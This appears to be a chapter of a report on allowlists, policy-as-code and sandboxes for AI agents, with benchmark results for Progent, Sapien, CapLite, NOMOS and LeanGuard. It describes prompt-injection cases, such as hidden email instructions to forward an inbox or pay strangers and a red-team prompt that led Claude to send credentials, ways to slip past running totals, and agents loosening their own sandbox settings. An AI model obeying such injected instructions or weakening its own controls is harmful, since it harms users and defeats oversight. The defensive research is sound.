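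An allowlist can grow without the people who depend on it knowing. In December 2021, Amazon accidentally gave a ready-made policy permission to read stored files, when it should only have allowed access to information about them.

As a result, people and programs hold many permissions they never use. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) covers 209 million accounts of people and programs in its customers' clouds in 2023. These accounts had 51,000 permissions, presumably meaning different kinds of permission, since there were far more accounts than permissions. They used only 2% of the 51,000, and Microsoft considered half of the 51,000 high-risk. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), which covers 2.4 million workers, found that 96% of permissions went unused over 90 days.

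Both companies sell products for managing permissions, so they benefit from alarming figures. Some unused permissions are also necessary, such as a bookkeeper's access to last year's accounts, which may be needed only once a year. But occasional tasks are unlikely to explain 96% of unused permissions.

Oso expects unused permissions to become more dangerous when AI agents inherit them. A bookkeeper who could change suppliers' bank details might never have noticed the permission or had reason to use it, but an agent looking for a way to settle an invoice might find it within minutes.

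### Work that nobody can list in advance

A fixed list of permitted actions suits an agent that only pays bills, but it suits a general-purpose assistant much less well, because the same action can be right for one request and wrong for another. In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to "refund the person who sent me money last week", which requires a payment. If the user had asked for a summary of the inbox, a payment would probably be theft. A fixed list has to permit the payment tool for both requests or for neither.

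Since 2025, researchers have mostly responded by building a narrow allowlist for each task. *PAuth* contrasts permission to make transfers with permission to transfer 100 dollars to Bob.

Such lists mainly defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, hoping the agent will obey them. An agent summarising the inbox might find a message telling it to send money to a stranger. If the list for that task doesn't include payments, the guard blocks the payment, however convincing the message was.

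### Who writes the list for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard in which an AI model writes the allowlist and revises it as the work proceeds. Suppose a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The model's first list permits only a search for that email. The email's task is to summarize recent messages and post the summary on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting on Slack.

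Before a change takes effect, a solver looks for any action that the new list would permit and the old one would not. If there are none, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person or a rule set in advance must approve it, so the set of permitted actions can't grow without approval. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If this fools the model into proposing a new entry for sending email, the solver detects the addition, and the person or rule can reject it.

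An AI model also writes Sapien's list, but it does so before the agent starts, from only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, so an attacker's email can't influence the list. The list specifies sequences of actions. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the invoices, and can then pay only Acme, and only an amount that matches what it has read. Progent's rules check one action at a time, so its model has to rewrite them once the agent has found the amount.

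Some requests don't contain enough information to write a complete allowlist. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives a web address, Sapien's first list permits the agent only to fetch that page. The model then writes the rest of the list based on the page's contents. Sapien can also use an AI model for yes/no checks that ordinary code can't do, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document.

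*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) proposes a guard that doesn't use an AI model to write its rules. Ordinary code first sorts the agent's tools into those that only read and those that change something. It checks the start of each tool's name and description for 14 verbs that indicate reading, such as "get" and "search", and 31 that indicate a change, such as "send" and "pay". It blocks any tool it can't classify.

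In CapLite, an AI model that sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions lists the writes the task will need, leaving blanks for anything it has to look up. The agent can then read whatever it needs, but nothing it reads can add a write to the list. Before each write, the code checks that every recipient, amount, account and web address appears word for word in the user's request, and CapLite asks the user to confirm any that don't.

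If the owner of the bookkeeping agent writes "Pay Hartley Paper 412.50 euros", CapLite can make that payment without asking, and a forged invoice can't change the payee or the amount. If the owner instead writes "Pay the Hartley Paper invoice", the amount appears only in the invoice, so CapLite has to ask.

CapLite still depends on hand-written lists, namely the 45 verbs and some words for recognising kinds of parameter. It used the verbs to classify all 74 tools correctly in the researchers' tests, but they could fail on other tools. A shopping tool named `check_out` and described as "Check out the basket" would count as read-only, because "check" is one of the 14 reading verbs.

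### Attacks stopped and tasks completed

All three guards have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and chat, with attacks planted in the data the agent reads. Shi and colleagues found that Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little effect on how many tasks the agent completed. On another benchmark, ASB, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o wrote the lists, and the researchers approved every addition automatically to imitate a careless user. When a careful person reviewed the lists, no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of changes to the lists needed approval.

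Progent did less well when smaller models wrote the lists. Xu and colleagues compared it with CapLite on 15 openly available models, most of them small enough to run on a single computer, and used each model both as the agent and for any part of the guard that needed one:

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
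| None | 2,322 of 13,935 | 59.4% | 50.2% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 of 13,935 | 43.8% | 40.6% | 63,400 |
| CapLite | 0 of 13,935 | 28.1% | 29.0% | 17,100 |

Progent's lists let some attacks through and also stopped agents from finishing legitimate tasks. Progent more than doubled the number of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, while CapLite used fewer than an agent with no guard. The number of tokens largely determines what a model costs to run.

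Xu and colleagues also checked the logs of all 25,452 CapLite runs, including those from additional attacks. They found no run in which the agent made a write that it hadn't committed to, or used a recipient or amount that the user hadn't stated or confirmed. CapLite's design rules out such violations, so the check mainly shows that the program works as designed. The guarantee doesn't cover the text of messages or the agent's final answer, which an attacker can still influence.

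Both of CapLite's main restrictions mattered. In a test with eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when the agent could add writes after reading, and 106 succeeded when the researchers removed the final check.

However, agents with CapLite completed fewer than half as many tasks as unguarded agents when there was no attack. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to poor planning by small models. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, completed 93.8% of the tasks without a guard and only 27.8% with CapLite. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from having to commit to every write in advance instead of adjusting the plan along the way.

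Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien differently. They supposed that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then checked whether the list permitted any sequence of actions that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model. An allowlist containing only tool names ruled out 83% to 87%. Because this test assumes the attacker fully controls the agent, its results can't be compared directly with the figures for Progent or CapLite.

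The gap was wider on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools, where the attacks used tools the task itself needed. Sapien ruled out 64.6% of the 212 attacks, while the list of tool names ruled out 32.4%. Most of the remaining attacks on both benchmarks depended on meaning, such as putting false information into a file the agent was supposed to write.

Agents completed almost as many tasks with Sapien's more detailed rules as without them. On AgentDojo, they completed between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks than they did with no guard. In 80 runs of Toolathlon tasks with four different models, they succeeded 43 times with Sapien and 45 times without it. The list of tool names often did worse than Sapien on Toolathlon. If a list can only permit or forbid the email tool as a whole, the model that writes the list may forbid it as too dangerous, and a task that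 needs one harmless email then fails. A richer rule language can therefore reduce both misses and false blocks.

The overhead is mostly time. Toolathlon tasks took an average of 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without a guard. The shorter AgentDojo tasks averaged 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12 to 62 without a guard.

Sapien reports refusals to the agent, so the user may notice a false block only when the task fails. On Toolathlon, agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one further attempt. On AgentDojo, a permitted action followed only 17 of 54 refusals. Some of the failures came from small mismatches. In one case, the rule rejected an action because the user had asked for the "London Luxury Hotel" and the database listed it as "London Luxury".

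### When the request is vague or malicious

Progent, Sapien and CapLite assume that the person making the request is entitled to make it and means no harm. If a dishonest employee tells the bookkeeping agent to pay a stranger 9,000 euros, an allowlist based on that request will permit the payment. Tiffany and colleagues leave such requests to the model's safety training and to content moderation.

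A firm can deal with this by keeping a fixed list as well. Progent supports permanent rules that the list for a particular task can't override. The owner could write a rule that forbids payments to anyone except the 40 suppliers, and the employee's request would then fail.

Vague requests are more common. When asked to "handle my inbox", Sapien writes a broad list. When asked to "reply to Bob" in an inbox with messages from two Bobs, it writes a list that permits a reply to either, even if one is an attacker. Progent may also permit more than the task needs, and the user may approve additions by mistake. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hidden instructions could lead Progent's updates to loosen its rules. The solver detects any such loosening, but somebody still has to reject it.

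With CapLite, the agent must ask before writing to anyone the user hasn't named, so a vague request leads to more questions. Nobody answered these questions in the experiments, so those tasks counted as failures and made up 8% to 12% of CapLite's failures when there was no attack. A real user could answer, although one who faced such questions all day might stop reading them.

The user may also let somebody else decide what is allowed. If the user tells an agent guarded by Sapien to follow the instructions in the accountant's email, the allowlist comes from that email. Anyone who can forge the email can then choose what the agent may do, without having to hide any instructions in it.

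### Where blocklists remain the practical choice

Email is like the casinos and shops in Schneier's argument, because nearly anyone might have a good reason to send a message. In the mid-1990s, mail administrators began sharing lists of addresses that sent spam, and email providers still use such lists. IEEE's *Blacklisting* adds the condition that the known bad senders should be fewer and more stable than the legitimate ones, and gives industrial control systems as an example of where allowlists work well.

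Costs matter too. Suppose an action matches no entry on any list, and has a probability p of being harmful. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false block. Allowing the action costs pM on average, and refusing it costs (1 − p)F. Default deny is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M).

Blocking a legitimate payment to an unknown payee might cost the firm 20 euros in delay and phone calls, while allowing a harmful one might cost 5,000 euros. Default deny is then cheaper if more than 0.4% of such payments are harmful. Blocking a legitimate email from an unknown sender might lose an order worth 50 euros, while letting a spam message through might cost ten cents of somebody's time. The firm should then accept email from unknown senders unless more than 99.8% of it is spam.

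Some emails do more damage than that. If one in 10,000 of the harmful messages that got through led to a fraud costing 50,000 euros, the average cost of a miss would rise to 5.10 euros. The threshold would fall to 91%, so a blocklist would still be better for most inboxes. The firm could reduce the damage by keeping the allowlist on its payments, so that an agent that received a fraudulent email could not send money to the fraudster.

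## Policies written as code

Suppose the owner of the bookkeeping agent decides that it may pay only the 40 suppliers, and never more than 5,000 euros at once. A programmer could build both rules into the payment software as if-statements. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons not to. Programmers easily leave out a "not" or nest two conditions wrongly. An auditor has to read the whole program to find out who may do what. And whenever the firm changes a rule, somebody has to change the program, perhaps in several places.

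The alternative is policy as code, in which the firm keeps its rules as text in a separate file. Before each action, the payment software sends the details to an engine, a separate program that checks them against the rules and returns "allow" or "deny". The firm can keep a record of every change to the file, test a new version on old payments before using it, and apply the same rules to several programs.

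Cedar is a language for writing such rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, developed it and released it as open source.

### Two rules for the pay tool

In Cedar, the owner's rules could look like this, with amounts in cents and only three of the 40 suppliers shown:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when {
  context.input.currency == "EUR" &&
  ["Hartley Paper", "Landlord", "Electricity company"]
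    .contains(context.input.payee)
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"pay", resource)
when { context.input.amount > 500000 };
```

The principal is whoever makes the request, and the resource is whatever the request concerns. Neither rule restricts them here. The engine decides in three steps:

1. If any forbid rule matches, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, allow.
3. Otherwise, refuse.

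A payment of 412.50 euros to Hartley Paper matches only the permit rule, so the engine allows it. A payment of 6,000 euros to Hartley Paper matches both rules, and the engine refuses it. A payment of 100 euros to a stranger matches neither rule, so the engine refuses it too.

The order of the rules doesn't matter, unlike in a firewall's list, because a forbid always overrides a permit. If the owner wants to allow one large insurance payment a year, they have to write the exception into the forbid rule, where anyone who reads the limit will also see the exception.

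Cedar's designers chose these rules partly to help readers. Only a permit can grant access, so readers need to understand just what each rule covers. A forbid rule keeps blocking the same requests whatever permits people add later. Cedar has no general loops, so every check finishes. The same request with the same data and rules always gets the same result.

Cedar can also add numbers, so if one call could contain three payments, a single forbid rule on their sum would replace the 502,503 box rules needed to enforce an exact limit of 1,000 dollars.

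### What a solver can prove

Because Cedar is so restricted, a program can check every possible request at once. Suppose the owner wants to be sure that the agent can never pay a stranger or exceed the limit. Let S be the set of suppliers. The two rules permit a payment exactly when

(currency = EUR) AND (payee in S) AND (amount ≤ 500,000),

and the payments that the owner fears are those for which

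(payee not in S) OR (amount > 500,000).

A solver looks for a payment that satisfies both formulas. No such payment exists, because its payee would have to be both in S and outside it, or its amount both within the limit and above it. The solver proves this for all 18 trillion payments without trying any of them. If the owner had forgotten the forbid rule, the solver would have found such a payment, for example 6,000 euros to Hartley Paper.

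Cutler and colleagues designed Cedar so that this search always gives a definite result and every example it finds is real. On their test policies, translating and solving each question took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The proofs concern a mathematical model of Cedar, so the developers also compare the working program with the model on random inputs, and have found nearly two dozen bugs this way.

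Some checks work even if the owner has not described any class of requests. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that allows refunds to customers who are both Gold and Platinum members. Nobody can be both, so the rule never allows anything, and its writer presumably meant "or". The solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In another example, a shop gives a bulk discount except on limited-edition products. Someone then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. A customer ordering 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, so the solver finds that the new version is more permissive, even though it is longer and looks stricter.

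A solver can't check whether the owner described the right class. If the owner types 50,000 euros instead of 5,000 in both the rule and the question, the proof still succeeds. It also succeeds if someone has tampered with the supplier records, which the formulas don't cover.

### Why AWS recommends lists of denials

A company with many AWS accounts can attach service control policies to them, which set limits that even an account's administrators can't exceed. AWS's *Identity Guide* recommends writing these policies as explicit denials "in most cases", which seems to contradict the case against blocklists.

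The reasons for the advice are practical. According to AWS, denials are usually shorter, which matters because the policies have a maximum size, and nobody has to update them when AWS adds a service. The *Identity Guide* adds that each denial works independently, whereas a broad permission can override a narrower one.

But the reason nobody has to update the list is that every new service is permitted by default. One of the guide's examples shows how that could go wrong. A company wants to stop its staff from connecting a private network to the internet. Several AWS services can create such a connection, so the sample policy has to name actions from each of them. If AWS launches another service that can do the same, staff will be able to make the connection again until somebody extends the list.

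The advice works because service control policies only set an upper limit on permissions and never grant them. AWS refuses an employee's request to use a service unless a separate policy grants access to it. Employees who have been granted access only to particular services therefore can't use a new one, even though the blocklist doesn't mention it.

A new action that the blocklist doesn't name is open from the first day to anyone with a wildcard permission for everything, which administrators often have. Only the service control policy can restrain these people. The blocklist's safety therefore depends on how narrow the permissions beneath it are, and a study of open-source cloud applications found that nearly half had more permissions than they needed.

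Companies that want new services blocked until approved can replace the default policy, which allows everything, with a list of permitted services, as AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains. They can also write an allowlist as a denial. For example, a rule in the *Identity Guide* denies requests to every region except Frankfurt, unless the action is on a list of exemptions, so it also covers regions that AWS has not opened yet.

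A customer had run into this problem with AWS's web firewall, whose actions use three different prefixes. In *Is there a list of APIs for all AWS Services*, David asked how to find all such names automatically to keep a policy up to date. The respondent suggested denying every service not on an allowlist, so that a future "waf3" would be blocked even if nobody noticed it.

Allowlists take more work to write than blocklists. According to the documentation for *aws-allowlister*, a Salesforce tool that generates them, people used to start by making a spreadsheet of services from AWS documents that named them inconsistently. AWS suggests combining an allowlist of approved services for the whole company with denials for particular dangerous actions. A blocklist can therefore be the better choice for one layer of protection, as long as another layer blocks anything unapproved.

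### Cedar rules for agents

AWS now sells the same kind of protection for agents through Policy, a component of AgentCore, its service that runs agents for companies. Policy became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). A gateway between the agent and its tools checks each call against Cedar rules and refuses any call that no rule permits. Because the gateway runs outside the agent's code, an attacker who tricks the AI model can't switch it off. However, the gateway doesn't protect tools that the agent can reach by another route.

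The owner can describe a rule in English, and an AI model translates it into Cedar. Software then checks that the tools and parameters in the rule exist, and a solver looks for rules that allow everything, allow nothing or contradict each other. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules always forbid, so the agent never tries to use it.

Cedar considers each request separately, so it can't catch a payment split across several requests. In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also depend on what the agent has already done. A Dogwood rule can require an earlier approval, limit how often an action happens or keep a running total. AgentCore supports Dogwood.

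Simultaneous requests can defeat a running total here, as they did in Peng and Wu's test, unless the writer of the rule chooses carefully what to count. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent with a limit of 5,000 dollars that requests three transfers of 2,000 dollars at almost the same moment. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, but changing one word makes it add up requests instead and refuse the third.

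AgentCore's running totals can't enforce a monthly budget because, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a rule can look back at most 24 hours. A rule also counts only actions from the current session, and the software that calls the gateway decides when a new session begins. If the bookkeeping firm's software started a new session for each batch of invoices, the agent could spend up to the limit in every batch. Changing a history-based rule ends the open sessions, and their replacements start with empty histories.

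InfoQ reports that Cedar's solver can't analyse Dogwood's conditions on past events, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. A daily limit depends on past events, so with these tools the firm can't have both a daily limit and a proof that covers its whole set of rules.

### Turning a written policy into rules

Many firms already have written policies for their staff. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a program that turns such a document into checks on tool calls. An AI model reads each clause and matches it to tools and to conditions from a fixed vocabulary, such as "the user has confirmed". The model does this five times, and the program keeps the rules that appear in most of the attempts. The finished rules run without an AI model, and each check takes microseconds.

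The raw rules are often unusable. One shop's policy required agents to authenticate the customer before doing anything else. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could have started. NOMOS found the problem by checking which tools could satisfy the condition, and exempted those tools.

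An airline's policy produced 79 candidate rules, 29 of which had defects of this general kind, and the shop's policy produced 53, seven of which had such defects. After NOMOS repaired or rejected the faulty rules, merged duplicates and dropped rules with too few votes, ten rules remained for the airline and five for the shop.

Other mistakes show up only when a rule is run. A telecom company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before asking for payment. The model produced a rule that forbade asking for payment while a bill was overdue, the only time the policy allowed it. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by replaying old conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in them.

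Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules with an agent based on Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In the airline tasks, 66.3% of the calls that changed something broke the policy without NOMOS, compared with 2.6% with it. A looser reading of the clause about confirmation lowers the first figure to 36.8%. In the shop tasks, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with NOMOS. These percentages cover only the clauses that the researchers had encoded for scoring. With NOMOS, the agent was also significantly more likely to complete the same airline task every time in two, three or four separate attempts.

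On AgentDojo's banking tasks, NOMOS cut the share of successful attacks from 46.5% to zero. When there was no attack, the agent completed 70.8% of tasks with NOMOS and 79.2% without a guard, a difference that could be due to chance. An allowlist that an AI model wrote for each task let 5.6% of attacks through. Most of those attacks involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't specify the account, so a list based on the request can't include it. NOMOS's rules came from the bank's policy, which allows payments only to people the user has named or paid before.

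The same rule caused a false block. One user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The payee's account number appeared only in that file, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment along with the fraudulent ones.

### When a fact is missing

A correct rule can still fail if the engine lacks a fact that the rule depends on. In Cedar, if a rule causes an error, for example by reading a field that the request doesn't have, the engine skips it. Skipping a permit is safe because the request then needs some other permit, but skipping a forbid can let a harmful request through. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when any rule fails, but a single faulty rule could then stop a whole application. Instead, they rely on a separate program that finds most such errors before the rules go into use.

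Prohibitions in NOMOS have the same weakness. A rule such as "refuse if the recipient is unknown" has no effect on a tool that has no field called "recipient". The compiler therefore prefers requirements such as "refuse unless the user has confirmed", which block the action when the required fact is missing.

In one test on the chat service Slack, the compiled rules included a prohibition that checked a field its tool did not have, so it never applied, and attackers' actions went through in 15 of 105 cases. When NOMOS replaced it with a broader rule that did apply, none went through, but the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%.

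The guard in *LEANGUARD*, published in November 2026, allows an action only if a permit applies, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies and none of these checks causes an error. Its developers wrote the rules in Lean and proved that the engine applies them exactly as the language defines them, including rules about earlier events. The proof doesn't show that the rules themselves are right.

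### What LeanGuard prevented and what it cost

LeanGuard's developers wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench's shop, airline and telecom tasks. They ran 278 tasks with five Qwen models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, in three conditions:

| Guard | Forbidden calls carried out | Tasks completed | Sessions that an AI judge flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | at least 33 | 72.7% | 9.7% |
| Refuses without a reason | 0 | 68.9% | 5.6% |
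| Refuses and gives the reason | 0 | 70.9% | 6.5% |

The 33 calls happened in 28 of the 1,390 unguarded sessions, or about 2%. The true number may be higher, because the researchers couldn't check afterwards whether a customer had agreed to an action. As with CapLite, the zeros follow from the design, so the other columns are more useful for deciding whether a firm should use the guard.

When LeanGuard refused calls without giving a reason, the share of completed tasks fell by 3.8 percentage points, a drop that chance would not easily explain. When it named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm", the share fell by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. Agents that received a reason also repeated blocked calls less often. They met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% for agents that received none. This supports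 the earlier suggestion that refusals should include a reason, although agents still did not complete most refused actions.

Task completion fell mainly in the shop. When refusals came with reasons, the share of tasks completed there dropped from 73.9% to 66.0%, while the airline and telecom figures rose slightly. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls. Of those, 164 broke no rules except two that the developers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy, and another 72 failed because of faults in the supporting software. About 14% of the refusals therefore had no basis in the policy LeanGuard was supposed to enforce.

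The losses were much larger on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where LeanGuard let agents read data but not change any. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of harmless tasks that agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard refused to register patients, so most later steps failed because the patient did not exist. In telecom, where harmless tasks rarely involve changes, agents completed as many as before, and the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The number of harmless tasks lost to default deny therefore depended on how well the permissions matched the work.

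### Harms that no rule mentions

LeanGuard did not stop 289 of the DTap attacks, though it allowed no calls that changed anything in any of them. The harm came from the agent's messages to the user, such as a false bill amount or a request for card details under a pretext. Rules about tool calls don't cover such messages, even if there is a proof that the engine applies the rules correctly.

In 8 of 288 banking attacks, NOMOS let the agent send the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before. The attacker gained nothing, but the user still lost the money. NOMOS had enforced the bank's policy correctly, because the policy allows payments to anyone in the transaction history.

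Policy as code fixes some of the problems with handwritten lists. The engine applies the rules the same way every time, the firm can test a change before it takes effect, and a policy needs far fewer rules when its language can add numbers and store state. These are good reasons to use it for a blocklist or an allowlist. But a solver can search only for harms someone has described, and a compiler can translate only the clauses a policy contains.

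The two Cedar rules for the bookkeeping agent would block every payment to a stranger, but they would let the agent pay the same Hartley Paper invoice twice. If the owner thought of this, they could add a Dogwood rule to block a second payment of the same amount to the same supplier. On AgentCore, however, that rule could check only the past 24 hours, so the agent could still pay a copy of the invoice that arrived a week later.

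## Sandboxes for agents that use tools

Rules in a language like Cedar work well for tools such as `pay`, which takes five short values. But a coding agent, which writes and tests software on somebody's computer, does much of its work by running commands. One command can start a program that the agent just wrote, and by Rice's theorem no guard can always determine in advance what such a program will do.

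### The usual gate on commands

Coding agents commonly check commands against two lists, as *One Goal, Many Commands* describes. The agent refuses any command that matches the blocklist, even if it also matches the allowlist. It runs any other command that matches the allowlist and asks the user about the rest. Users can usually edit the lists, and some agents let them add a command to the allowlist while they work so that they don't have to answer the same request again.

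In theory, a gap in this blocklist does little harm, because a dangerous command that nobody listed goes to the user, who can refuse it. This protection depends on how carefully people read the requests.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that this figure comes from the company's own usage data. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), also from Anthropic, gives a newer figure of 97%.

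A perfectly attentive user would still approve 99% of requests if one in 100 were dangerous, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them before it starts work, so they are willing to refuse when they are paying attention.

Anthropic tested this more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most requests with an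 automatic classifier. Neither point easily explains why refusals were less common later in a session.

People who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a secret without leaving a trace in the code, so a later code review won't catch it.

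Developers who knew of security or privacy problems approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. The survey doesn't show why, but perhaps people who use agents heavily hear about more problems and also have more approval requests to answer. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing those that were incomplete, duplicated, suspiciously fast or otherwise unreliable. The sample was not meant to represent developers in general.

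If users catch so little, the gate depends mainly on the blocklist. Suppose the blocklist stops 90% of dangerous commands, and users refuse 13.6% of the rest. Then 8.6% of dangerous commands still run, compared with 10% if the agent never asked.

Real blocklists leave many gaps. *One Goal, Many Commands* tested 1,709 blocklists published on GitHub and found that 69.0–98.6% of them failed to fully block operations they were meant to block, and that completing a list could take an average of 217 more commands. This strongly supports premise 3, although it doesn't show how often agents or attackers use the gaps.

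Users also widen the allowlist. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a permission request. Many of these rules covered almost everything, like wildcards in cloud permissions. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

### Limits on what a command can reach

A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach, whatever command it runs. The operating system enforces these limits. A program can open a file or connect to another computer only through the operating system, which can deny the request.

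Suppose the bookkeeping firm lets its agent run scripts on a computer that also holds the supplier records. A blocklist would have to cover every command that can change a file. A sandbox needs only one setting, which makes the folder of records read-only. The operating system then blocks any script that tries to change a record, however it is written, because every command that could make the change needs write access to the records.

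This also avoids the problem that Rice's theorem describes. Like Schneider's guards, the operating system blocks an attempt to change the records when it happens, so it doesn't have to predict whether a script will make one.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a gate can inspect a command before it starts, but not the programs that the command then launches. The operating system's limits apply to those programs too.

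In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine instructions but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The employee ran it. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 repeated attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, a check on whether Claude was following the user's wishes could not catch this. Anthropic concluded that the only defence in such a case is the environment, which can block the connection or keep the credentials out of reach.

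### What the defaults allow

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs commands on the user's computer. In *Inside the Codex sandbox*, Bolin (2026) introduces a sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows that enforces file and network limits the user controls. Bolin describes it as one layer of protection on top of OpenAI's training and alignment work.

Codex uses its sandbox by default, with network access turned off, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Codex can keep working without asking while a task stays within the sandbox's limits. When it needs to go beyond them, it asks for approval, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Users can instead tell Codex never to ask, or choose a full-access mode that OpenAI describes as having no file or network boundaries.

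Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. Once it is on, its limits resemble those of Codex:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on by default | Yes | No |
| Files that commands can read | Almost all | Most, including files of credentials |
| Files that commands can change | Those in the project folder | Those in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds |
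| Internet access | None | Through a filter with a list of permitted sites, which starts empty |

Both sandboxes deny file changes by default and permit them only in a few folders, but they permit almost all file reading. A Claude Code user who wants to hide credentials from the agent's commands has to list them, and may forget some. The network limit reduces the damage, because a command that has read a secret can send it only over a permitted connection.

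NVIDIA recommends stricter settings that also block reading outside the project folder, except where a task needs it, and give the agent only the credentials for its current task. Such limits are harder to set for a coding agent than for the bookkeeping agent. Windows has a built-in sandbox for programs whose needs are known in advance, but Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that it didn't suit Codex, which chooses its tools to fit each task.

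In September 2026, GitHub (2026) described a sandbox for its Copilot app. The sandbox is also off by default. Its settings specify which folders commands can read, which they can change and which they can't open, as well as the networks and credentials they can use. If the operating system can't enforce these limits, the agent's commands fail with an error instead of running without a sandbox, in line with the principle of fail-safe defaults.

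### Two attempts to block the internet

OpenAI's first attempt at a Windows sandbox had one part that limited resources and another that worked more like a blocklist. To limit changes to files, Wiesen's team created a separate identity for the sandbox. Windows then let a command change a file only if both the user and the sandbox identity had permission. The team gave the sandbox identity permission for the project folder and any folders the user had added, and this worked.

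Blocking the internet was harder, because the team couldn't use the Windows firewall without administrator rights, which it didn't want to ask users for. Instead, it changed settings that common network programs read, so that their connections would fail. Wiesen calls this protection "advisory". It stopped much ordinary traffic, but malicious programs could ignore the settings and still connect, as could harmless ones whose developers had handled connections differently.

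The current version requires administrator rights during installation. It runs commands under a separate Windows account, and a firewall rule blocks all outgoing connections from that account. The team no longer has to know which programs might connect or how.

The new design made reading files more complicated. One Windows user normally can't open another's personal folder, so the sandbox account couldn't read many of the files that Codex needed. The installer now gives the account access to a list of commonly used folders, which Wiesen describes as "best-effort". If the list misses a folder that Codex needs, the task may fail, whereas a gap in the network settings could have let data out.

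### Controls that the agent can't change

A sandbox is of little use if the agent can switch it off. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has tools, a place to run code and access to live cloud systems. Two of the company's engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describe its design in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026). They assume that the agent will eventually do something wrong, either because someone tricks it or because it makes a mistake. They argue that an agent that can inspect or influence the environment holding a control is one tool call away from bypassing that control.

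After a year of running the agent on live systems, Microsoft moved control out of the model and into the surrounding software. The agent also has narrow permissions and short-lived credentials. Mehta and Agarwal still want a person to approve irreversible actions with serious consequences. But they write that a person who had to approve every meaningful action would still be operating the system "one click at a time".

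Coding agents have a similar problem with their own settings, which may be in the folder where the agent is working. An agent that can edit them might loosen its own limits or add a program that later runs outside the sandbox. Codex's Windows sandbox therefore prevents commands from changing certain project folders, including the one for Codex's settings. NVIDIA considers such protection mandatory and advises developers not to let users approve exceptions.

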